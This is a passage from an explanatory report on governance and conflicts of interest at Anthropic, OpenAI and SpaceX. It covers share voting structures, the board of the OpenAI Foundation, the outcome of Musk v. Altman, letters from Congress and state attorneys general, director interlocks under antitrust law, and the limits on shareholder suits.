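Dario Amodei also votes 4.6 million shares that belong to donor-advised funds, charitable accounts whose donors recommend where the money goes. The funds gave him proxies that they cannot revoke. The shares were worth about $384 million at the offer price but carry only about 0.03% of the votes, so they don't affect who controls Anthropic today.

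The arrangement could matter later if the founders repeated it on a large scale. They have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Once their Class F share lapses, their Class A stock, about 22% of the class, will be their only source of votes. If they gave away 80% of that stock along with its votes, they would have about 4.5% left, but if they kept proxies over all of it, they would still have the full 22%. Nobody has reported that they plan to keep such proxies. Anthropic, by contrast, used non-voting Class N shares for its own charitable fund, which is to receive at least 5% of the company's stock.

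The pledges also reduce, but do not end, the founders' conflict between profit and safety. A founder's 240 million shares were worth about $20 billion at the offer price. If a safety delay cut Anthropic's value by 10%, the holding would lose $2 billion, including $400 million from the fifth that the founder plans to keep.

#### Directors who wanted to buy at the listing

Anthropic completed its listing on 19 November 2026. The Tech Portal reports that it priced the shares at $83, above its range of $70 to $78, and sold about 980 million of them for $81.3 billion. Trading opened at $111.50. Each founder sold 3.4 million shares for roughly $280 million. About 956 million of the shares sold were new, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, so the founders supplied nearly all the rest. They have agreed not to sell more for up to a year,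 with some exceptions.

Two directors had told the company that they might buy stock, though neither was obliged to. A donor-advised fund that Hastings set up expressed interest in up to $300 million. Christopher Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft, and his wife were interested in up to $3 million through a trust.

A director who plans to buy shares benefits from a low price, while the company he serves benefits from a high one. The temptation here is weak given the amounts. If the Liddells bought the full $3 million, each dollar off the price would have saved them about $36,000 and cost Anthropic more than $900 million. Their shares would have gained about $1 million by the opening trade. Hastings's fund could have gained around $100 million, but he could not take that money back.

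A longer-lasting problem is that the trustees own no shares, but the directors they elect may own many. Narasimhan holds 176,050 shares, worth $14.6 million at the offer price. He and Liddell made up the board's safety and risk committee at the time of the prospectus. If they advised a delay that lowered Anthropic's value by 10%, Narasimhan would lose almost $1.5 million. The head of a drug company can afford that, and shares are a normal way to pay directors. But Anthropic could pay this committee's members in cash for a trivial sum, which would remove any doubt about whether they could afford to recommend a delay.

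### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation has more formal power than Anthropic's trust. It appoints every director of the business arm, OpenAI Group, rather than four of seven, and the shareholders cannot vote to abolish it.

The OpenAI Foundation is also an owner of the company. OpenAI was recently seeking money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. If the Foundation still held the 26% it had after the restructuring, a safety decision that cut that value by 10% would cost it $36 billion that it could otherwise give away. The directors would not lose their own money, but a charity's directors naturally want their charity to be rich. The stake also has an advantage, because the Foundation loses money when managers overpay a supplier, whereas Anthropic's trustees would not.

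Most of the Foundation's directors are also directors of the Group, which keeps the Foundation well informed but leaves few directors to act independently on what it learns. Suppose the Foundation has ten directors, eight of whom sit on both boards, and the Group signs a bad contract with a company that its chief executive partly owns. If the two directors who sit only on the Foundation's board want to replace the Group's board, they need six votes, so at least four of the people who approved the contract would have to vote against their own decision.

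When the attorneys general of Delaware and California accepted the restructuring in October 2025, they set conditions that partly address this. The Group's directors must consider only the mission when deciding on safety and security. The safety committee, which can halt the release of a model, stays within the Foundation, and its chair, Zico Kolter, may not be a director of the Group. The Foundation also had a year to ensure that at least two of its directors were not on the Group's board. Christiano joined the Foundation about a month before that deadline, and he and Kolter appear to be the two directors who meet the requirement.

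These conditions would help most if the Group wanted to release a dangerous model to please its investors. They would not have stopped Altman from proposing that OpenAI invest in Helion, because buying a stake in a fusion company is not a safety question. To manage that kind of conflict, OpenAI depends on its ordinary conflict policy and on directors who supervise Altman in two organisations.

In *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026), Harvard law professor Jesse Fried says that Altman selected the current board himself. This overstates the evidence, since Microsoft and the outgoing board also had a say in who joined. Fried's view that the conditions may not last is more convincing. He said he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify them so that it could sell its shares at a good price.

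### SpaceX and control by one person

SpaceX has no trust, foundation or group of founders that could outvote Elon Musk, who holds about 85% of the votes. Independent directors know, without Musk saying so, that he could decline to re-elect them if they objected to the prices in Valor's chip leases or questioned SpaceX's need for more than 1,000 Cybertrucks.

Control by one person has some merits. Outsiders know who is responsible, and a supplier has no reason to cultivate a shadow board when it can ask the owner. Musk also loses at least $40 of every $100 that SpaceX overpays an outsider, while an Anthropic founder, with about 1.8% of the company, would lose less than $2. Under the formula for outside holdings, an Anthropic founder with a stake in a supplier would therefore be far more tempted than Musk by an overpriced deal, so Anthropic needs its outside check more than SpaceX does.

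The gap between votes and ownership is also wider at Anthropic, where the founders have about 61% of the general votes and at most 13% of the shares. Their votes do not elect most of the board, which makes up for this gap. A founder who wanted Anthropic to buy from his own company would face four directors he did not choose, whereas Musk can replace his board.

### The argument against insulating leaders from investors

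Investors are often an AI company's most demanding critics. They push it to move faster, but they also notice when the chief executive buys from friends. A structure that protects leaders from investors' impatience therefore also protects them from this scrutiny.

Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, make a broader case against such structures. They call people like the OpenAI Foundation's directors and Anthropic's trustees "self-appointed mission guardians". They argue that a company cannot measure benefit to humanity well enough to reward guardians for achieving it, and that investors cannot dismiss guardians who pursue it badly. The common worry is that guardians will give in to commercial pressure and do too little for their mission, but Fried and Reiter think they may also go too far, harming both investors and the mission.

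The main example is Ben & Jerry's, an American ice cream maker known for its progressive politics. When the consumer goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to a board whose independent directors chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the ice cream maker's social mission. Unilever kept control of finance and operations. The two sides settled their disagreements privately for about 20 years. In July 2021 the independent directors announced, over Unilever's objections, that they would not renew the licence of the firm that made and sold the ice cream in Israel.

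Gioino reports that American states sold Unilever securities, customers on both sides of the dispute boycotted the company, and its market value fell by $20 billion to $26 billion in the following months. The directors had wanted to stop sales of the ice cream there, but their actions led Unilever in 2022 to give the Israeli firm a permanent right to keep selling it. Unilever spun off its ice cream business in 2025.

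Ben & Jerry's is a useful warning, but the boycott cannot explain all of Unilever's loss. Unilever's shares also fell sharply in January 2022, when investors disliked its attempt to buy a drug company's consumer health business. Fried and Reiter's only other example of failure is OpenAI's dismissal of Altman in 2023. Fried also discloses that he was an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.

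Another reading blames the parent company. *Social Mission Impossible* (2024), a law review article, argues that owning a mission-driven company through a parent exposes the mission to an unchecked sole shareholder, and that the parent should owe the company duties similar to a director's. On this view, the guardians failed because they were too weak, since Unilever could sell the Israeli business without them. OpenAI's directors were also too weak in 2023. They had all the legal power they needed, but lost because the staff and Microsoft could do without them. In both cases, the guardians started a fight they could not win. That is a reason to be careful about starting one, but it does little to settle whether investors should be able to dismiss guardians.

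Fried and Reiter preferred Anthropic's design because a supermajority of investors could remove the guardians, a power they called a "kill switch". Fried told Gioino that he expected guardians to give way when investors strongly opposed their plans. The paper was published in May 2026, before the founders' share became public. If thezvi has read the prospectus correctly, the founders and employees now hold that power. The trustees would still have a reason to be cautious, but they would have to avoid offending the managers and staff they are supposed to watch. Outside investors, who would lose most from a founder's self-dealing, would no longer have a say in removing the trustees.

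#### The founders' reply

The founders say in the prospectus that they are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". After the listing, Amodei wrote that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems are safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he added. Anthropic has also warned investors, including those who bought at $83, that its structure may lead to decisions that hurt the share price.

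Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, says in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* that Twitter's directors would have breached their duties if they had refused Musk's very high offer because they thought him the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation may refuse on those grounds. This matters at a company with dangerous technology, because dispersed shareholders would usually sell a controlling stake to the highest bidder, whoever that was.

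The reply is weaker on who checks the stewards. Amodei's promise is evidence only of what he intended when he made it, and thezvi reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic would slow its development only together with the rest of the industry. The seven founders have stayed together since they left OpenAI, so they may trust one another too much to ask awkward questions. Anthropic's trust is the formal check on the founders, and it is a real check as long as employees do not vote with them against it.

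Few companies seem eager to copy these structures. According to Gioino, Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, who both saw OpenAI's board fail firsthand, founded their own companies without guardians. Fried and Reiter write that guardians at one company may do little good, because competitors can do whatever it declines to do.

A company could also insulate its leaders from investors on some subjects and not others. The conditions at OpenAI do this to a limited extent, since they cover safety but not ordinary purchases. A charter could go further by giving outside shareholders a binding vote on any large deal in which a founder or director has a stake, and by excluding the founders' special share from the count. Such a rule would leave Anthropic's founders with everything they need to run a careful laboratory. At SpaceX, it would have let investors vote on the guarantee for Valor's leases without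 giving them any say over rockets.

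## Enforcement by courts, regulators and legislators

A shareholder vote can stop a bad deal only before the company signs it. After that, someone has to sue or persuade an official to act. Elon Musk, who could afford a lawsuit, sued OpenAI.

### *Musk v. Altman*

Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit and gave it $38 million. In August 2024 he sued Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI in a federal court in California, and later that year he added Microsoft as a defendant. His amended complaint contained 26 claims, including breach of contract and racketeering, according to the Justice Department and FTC's *Statement of Interest of the United States and Federal Trade Commission* (2025). Few of them reached the trial in the spring of 2026. Musk dropped his fraud claims just before it began (Mekelburg and Burnson, *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial*, 2026).

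The main claim left was breach of charitable trust. Someone who accepts money for a stated charitable purpose may have a legal duty to spend it on that purpose, and Musk argued that OpenAI's leaders broke this duty by building a for-profit business. He also claimed that they had kept gains that were not rightfully theirs (unjust enrichment) and that Microsoft had knowingly helped. In the complaint, Musk also accused Altman of self-dealing by steering OpenAI towards companies he partly owned, such as Helion. At the trial, this accusation served as evidence for the other claims rather than as a separate claim.

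Musk wanted $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and OpenAI's return to being fully a nonprofit. Only removing Altman would have affected his conflicts of interest, which would have ended with his job.

After three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had not sued in time. That was the first question on the verdict form, and they did not reach the others, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). The jury was advisory, so the decision belonged to Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who adopted the verdict and said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for it, Michigan Public (2026) reported.

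Musk filed his claim for breach of charitable trust in August 2024, so the three-year deadline barred it if the harm he alleged came before August 2021. The cut-off was August 2022 for unjust enrichment and November 2021 for the claim against Microsoft. OpenAI had created its for-profit arm and taken Microsoft's first $1 billion in 2019.

Most of the dealings that raise questions about Altman's conflicts came after all three dates. He first proposed Helion to the board in late 2022, and the Reddit agreement dates from 2024. The jurors considered when OpenAI's change of direction had harmed Musk, so the verdict neither clears Altman over these deals nor stops anyone else from suing over them. The main exception is Brockman's interest in Altman's family office, which dates from 2017 and which Musk learned of that year.

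| Question | Who dealt with it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Could Musk sue, as a donor? | The judge, in January 2026 | She let the case go to trial |
| Did he sue in time? | The jury and the judge, in May 2026 | No |
| Did his gifts create a charitable trust? | Nobody | Argued, not decided |
| Did Altman or Brockman put their own interests first? | Nobody | Evidence heard, no finding |
| Did Microsoft help anyone breach a duty? | Nobody | Evidence heard, no finding |
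| Did Microsoft and OpenAI break antitrust law? | Left for a possible second phase | Open in July 2026 |

Musk wrote afterwards that there was "no question" that the two men had enriched themselves by stealing a charity, and OpenAI's lead lawyer said the jury had seen through a contrived lawsuit (International Business Times Australia, *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*, 2026), but the verdict supports neither statement.

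Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, but it is unclear whether he has. xAI appealed to the same court in the summer, but in a separate case about data-centre trade secrets. *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss* (Swift and Wilts, 2026) reported that Gonzalez Rogers issued an order in July that could let Musk's antitrust claims go ahead, though she has been sceptical of them. A losing party in federal court usually cannot appeal until the judge has dealt with every claim, so the charity ruling may not reach a higher court for some time.

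The trial's lasting result is its evidence. Witnesses testified under oath and faced hostile questions, so the record is more reliable than press reports based on unnamed sources. Altman denied using his position to increase the value of his holdings, and no judge or jury has ruled on the question.

### The House Oversight Committee

On 8 May 2026, during the trial, James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Altman. He asked that by 22 May OpenAI provide a briefing from its lawyer who oversees the audit committee's work on conflicts, and every document about that committee since 2015. He did not ask Altman to testify.

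A letter of this kind is a request. If a company ignores it, the committee can issue a subpoena ordering it to produce documents or appear, and the full House can vote to hold anyone who defies the subpoena in contempt. OpenAI did not immediately comment, and it is unclear what, if anything, it handed over. House investigations lapse when a Congress ends, so the next chairman would have to start again after this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

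Comer says he is worried that nonprofits' money is going into start-ups to raise the value of shares held by the nonprofits' own leaders. His main example, Helion, fits only in part. OpenAI's staff turned down the $500 million investment, and by 2026 the money would have come overwhelmingly from investors and customers, not donors. But the OpenAI Foundation owned 26% of OpenAI's business after the restructuring, so the charity would have borne about $130 million of the loss if Helion had failed.

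Comer also repeated a press account that the board dismissed Altman because it knew so little about his investments, but this was only one of the directors' complaints.

### The attorneys general and the SEC

Four days later, ten Republican state attorneys general, led by Austin Knudsen of Montana, asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to examine OpenAI's filings closely before any listing. Hindustan Times, carrying a Wall Street Journal report, named Florida, Iowa, Louisiana, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. The final letter also included Alabama, Arkansas, Idaho and Oklahoma, according to the West Virginia Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General McCuskey, coalition of AGs urge SEC to review OpenAI*.

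The state officials' best argument is about people who would own OpenAI's shares without choosing to buy them. State pension funds put much of their money into funds that copy a market index, so they would be "forced buyers" once OpenAI joined the index, according to the letter quoted in Bloomberg Law's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI's Public Offering* (2026). If OpenAI made up 1% of the index, a pension fund with $20 billion in such a fund would own $200 million of OpenAI, whatever the pension fund's trustees thought of Altman.

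They also wrote that Altman's interests have "only limited alignment" with OpenAI's performance because he has no direct stake in the company. That is true, but even a large block of OpenAI shares would not have outweighed his potential paper gain from the Helion proposal.

The attorneys general said the SEC "must not permit that apparent misconduct to persist" if OpenAI lists, but the SEC has little power to stop it. The SEC checks whether a company tells investors what they need to know, and can hold up a share sale until it does. If OpenAI disclosed all of Altman's holdings and he kept them, the SEC would have no obvious ground for stopping the sale. SpaceX sold its shares after disclosing Valor's chip leases and Musk's freedom to compete with SpaceX.

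### Who is complaining, and about what

Almost everyone pressing these complaints has some reason to dislike OpenAI or favour its competitor. Musk owns a large part of a rival. Comer supported Musk's government cost-cutting project in 2025, according to Hindustan Times. When the Federal Trade Commission joined a filing on antitrust law in Musk's case, Andrew Ferguson, who became its chairman soon afterwards, wrote in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025) that he was glad the agency was defending Musk after "a multi-year war" against him. In April 2026 OpenAI likewise asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to investigate Musk for "improper and anti-competitive behavior", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026).

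Partisanship does not fully explain Comer's concerns about self-dealing. Altman is also an ally of President Trump and has backed Republican efforts to pass industry-friendly AI rules. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of labour, philanthropic and civic groups that is not allied with Musk, raised much the same concerns two days before Comer did.

A bigger weakness is that Comer and the attorneys general relied on the same Wall Street Journal investigation. Their letters therefore add official weight to its findings without confirming them. The independent support comes from the trial exhibits and testimony.

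On that evidence, the charge that Altman had undisclosed conflicts of interest is partly right for the period before November 2023, when directors had no full list of his holdings, although he had told them about Helion. The charge of a "history of self-dealing" is weaker. He repeatedly brought OpenAI together with companies he partly owned, and the reported Helion proposal would have greatly increased his wealth on paper, but nobody has identified a signed contract in which OpenAI overpaid one of those companies. Outsiders can't test whether it did, which is the allegation that would matter most to an investor, because the contracts and the audit committee's minutes are private.

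OpenAI faces other inquiries that do not concern its leaders' finances and so are not further evidence of self-dealing. Fortune (2026) reported in June on a multistate investigation into possible harm to users, and a later letter from Republican attorneys general was about a hacking incident involving the company's AI agents.

### What the delayed listing does to disclosure

The Indian Express reported that Altman has ruled out a listing in 2026, so OpenAI's confidential draft remains with the SEC, whose staff can comment on it privately. The attorneys general wanted a public document, but they will not get one until the company decides to list.

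Postponement also spares the pension funds for now, because index funds don't buy shares in private companies. The law against securities fraud covers private share sales too, so the SEC can still act if OpenAI misleads investors in them. But the SEC cannot make the company publish a list of insiders' deals.

OpenAI could have to start reporting publicly if its shares spread widely enough. The requirement applies to an American company with more than $10 million of assets once 2,000 people hold a class of its shares, or 500 who don't meet the legal test for wealthy or expert investors. But employees who received their shares as pay don't count, and a fund with thousands of backers normally counts as one holder, so a company can become very large before it has to report.

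Waiting may also reduce what the public learns, because a first registration statement covers only about the previous three financial years. A statement filed in 2027 would go back to the start of 2024, the year OpenAI signed its first agreement with Helion. One filed in 2028 would go back only to the start of 2025, and could omit that agreement unless it was still in force.

### Attorneys general as supervisors of charities

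The ten Republican attorneys general wrote to the SEC partly because they have little direct authority over OpenAI. The attorneys general of Delaware, where its nonprofit is incorporated, and California, where it is based, do have that authority. Attorneys general who supervise charities are better equipped than the SEC to address conflicts of interest, because they can demand a charity's records, go to court to recover misused assets, and ask a judge to remove its directors.

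In practice both officials negotiated. By January 2025 California's Rob Bonta was asking OpenAI how it planned to move assets out of the nonprofit, according to The Markup (2025). The talks ended in October 2025, when OpenAI accepted the conditions on safety and board appointments because it needed the two offices not to oppose its restructuring. It no longer needs that, so the offices have less bargaining power.

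EyesOnOpenAI wants Bonta to reopen the agreement. In a May 2026 letter, summarised in the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026), the coalition asks for an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets and a review of whether the Foundation's structure protects against conflicts. It suggests that OpenAI withheld important facts from Bonta while he was considering the deal. If so, he would have a strong reason to act, but the coalition has not shown which facts he lacked.

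Some of its other evidence is overstated. The coalition says Altman's text messages with Microsoft's executives raise the question of whether Microsoft hand-picked OpenAI's board. The messages show Microsoft keeping two candidates off the board, but it had little success getting the people it suggested appointed. Blocking candidates is a serious form of influence over a charity, and Bonta could reasonably ask about it without accepting that Microsoft hand-picked the board.

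### Directors of competing companies

Section 8 of the Clayton Act, an American antitrust law, forbids anyone to be a director or officer of two competing companies at the same time, even if nobody can prove that the overlap caused harm. Congress wanted to prevent companies with a shared director from being tempted to swap secrets or coordinate prices.

The ban has size limits, which the government adjusts every year. According to a January 2025 filing by the Justice Department and FTC, it applied only if each company had more than $48.6 million of capital and profits. The ban does not apply if either company's competing sales are below $4.9 million or below 2% of its total sales, or if competing sales are below 4% of total sales at both companies. A director who was eligible when elected has a year to leave if the two companies later become competitors.

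The 2% test matters for Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board and runs Sierra. If OpenAI had $50 billion in annual sales, its sales of products that compete with Sierra's would have to reach $1 billion before section 8 applied, however closely the two companies competed. Because the threshold rises with total sales, an AI developer can more easily share a director with a small competitor as it grows.

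Musk's lawsuit raised two possible breaches. Reid Hoffman sat on the boards of both OpenAI and Microsoft from 2017 to 2023, and Microsoft executive Deannah Templeton was the company's observer at OpenAI from November 2023 to July 2024. OpenAI sold very little before it launched ChatGPT in late 2022, so the sales limits probably excused most of Hoffman's overlap. Templeton's role is a better test of the ban, because OpenAI was a large business by then. The agencies argued that a company can't avoid the ban by giving its representative a different title, and that a court may still have reason to consider an overlap after it ends, because the information isn't lost when the person leaves. They took no position on the facts. The law firm Cadwalader said in a memo that it expected the FTC to keep this view of the law under its new leadership.

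Swift (2026), in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about US antitrust claims*, pointed out that witnesses spent much of the trial describing intense competition in AI, which makes it harder for Musk to argue in his antitrust claims that Microsoft and OpenAI suppressed it. The same testimony may help him on section 8 alone, because he would only have to show that the two companies compete.

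The rule does not apply to suppliers without a board seat, so Amazon and Google can hold large stakes in Anthropic while selling rival models. It also does not cover an executive's shareholdings. The rule could one day matter at SpaceX, whose charter leaves Musk free to run competing businesses, because a charter can waive the company's own right to complain but not antitrust law.

### Suing as a shareholder

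When an insider deal hurts a company, the claim belongs to the company, and its board decides whether to pursue it. Because the directors may have approved the deal themselves, a shareholder can bring a *derivative suit* on the company's behalf, with any money recovered going to the company. Richard Tornetta owned only nine Tesla shares when he sued over Musk's pay.

He could not do the same at SpaceX. A 2025 Texas law lets a listed company set a minimum shareholding of up to 3% for bringing a derivative suit, and SpaceX chose 3%, which was worth about $51 billion at the offering price. CalPERS, the largest public pension fund in the country, would have to invest about a tenth of its assets in SpaceX to qualify. Valor Equity Partners owns 3.8%, which is enough to sue, but it is the other party to the chip leases that a shareholder might want to challenge.

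A plaintiff who met that requirement would still have to show more than a conflict and a bad price. For listed companies, the Texas law presumes that directors acted properly, and a shareholder generally has to prove fraud, intentional misconduct or a knowing breach of the law.

SpaceX also requires shareholders to take disputes to arbitration, a private hearing before someone the parties pay to decide the case. This matters most for investors who say the company misled them. Suppose SpaceX had hidden an insider deal and 100,000 small investors each lost $500 when it came out. A law firm would bring one case for the combined $50 million in exchange for a share of the winnings. If each investor had to claim separately, as arbitration clauses commonly require, hardly any would spend thousands of dollars on lawyers to recover $500.

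Arbitrators rarely publish their reasons, and the hearings are closed. If *Musk v. Altman* had gone to arbitration, the public would probably never have seen the list of Altman's holdings. Delaware requires companies to leave at least one of its courts open to shareholders' claims, which in effect bars clauses that force those claims into arbitration.

There is a reasonable case for making shareholder suits harder to bring. Most of Tesla's disinterested shareholders had approved Musk's pay, yet Tornetta's suit tied it up for seven years and won $1. Companies settle weak cases, at other shareholders' expense, because fighting them costs more. Requiring a stake of about $1 million would screen out most nuisance suits, but a $51 billion minimum excludes almost everyone, including the pension funds with the staff and motive to pick good cases.

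Delaware has also narrowed shareholders' right to inspect a company's records, which they usually do before suing. Since 2025 they normally get only formal documents such as minutes and board papers, not emails. These documents include directors' independence questionnaires, so a shareholder with good grounds for suspicion can still check what a director declared.

### Standing to defend a public purpose

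Courts hear a complaint only from someone with *standing*, a recognised right to bring it. An investor who loses money has an obvious claim. OpenAI's mission is meant to benefit humanity, but courts do not let any member of the public sue when that mission suffers, because charities open to such suits would spend most of their time in court. Enforcement therefore falls mostly to attorneys general. A charity's directors can usually sue their colleagues too, but only while they are still on the board.

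Musk claimed standing to sue as a donor. OpenAI replied that he lacked standing and that there was no charitable trust for him to enforce. Gonzalez Rogers said in March 2025 that if his donations had created a trust, the balance "would certainly tip toward plaintiffs". Geeta Kohli Tewari, a law professor, told Fortune (2025) that without a binding contract a donor can't control what a nonprofit becomes. In January 2026 the judge held that Musk did not lose his right to sue by giving through an intermediary, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026). During the trial the two sides still disputed whether OpenAI had "solicited" his gifts, and his claim to standing partly depended on this. The verdict was on timing and did not settle the point.

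Donors are poorly suited to enforcing a nonprofit's duties, even if the law lets them sue. Few can afford to fight a company in court for years, and those who can may, like Musk, own a competitor. The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* concludes that private individuals can't be relied on to enforce these duties.

Under Section 367 of the Delaware Code, shareholders of a public benefit corporation can sue directors for failing to balance profit against the public purpose only if they together own at least 2% of the company. At a listed company, $2 million of shares is enough if that is less than 2%.

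| Organisation | Who can sue over its public purpose |
|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation (charity) | Attorneys general, its own directors, possibly donors |
| OpenAI Group (unlisted PBC) | Holders of 2%, about $28 billion at a $1.4 trillion valuation |
| Anthropic (listed PBC) | Holders of $2 million of shares, about 24,000 at the offer price |
| SpaceX | Nobody, since it is not a PBC |

While OpenAI stays private, the shareholding needed to bring such a lawsuit is worth about 14,000 times what it would be after a listing. The Foundation and Microsoft each own enough to sue, but the Foundation can replace the directors instead, and Microsoft is unlikely to object that OpenAI puts too much weight on profit. At Anthropic, a few dozen employees or a modest charity could pool enough shares to sue, but they would still have to show that the directors were uninformed or had a personal stake.

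Someone who owns no shares in OpenAI but thinks it has betrayed its purpose can write to the attorney general of California or Delaware, as EyesOnOpenAI did. Neither attorney general has to act.
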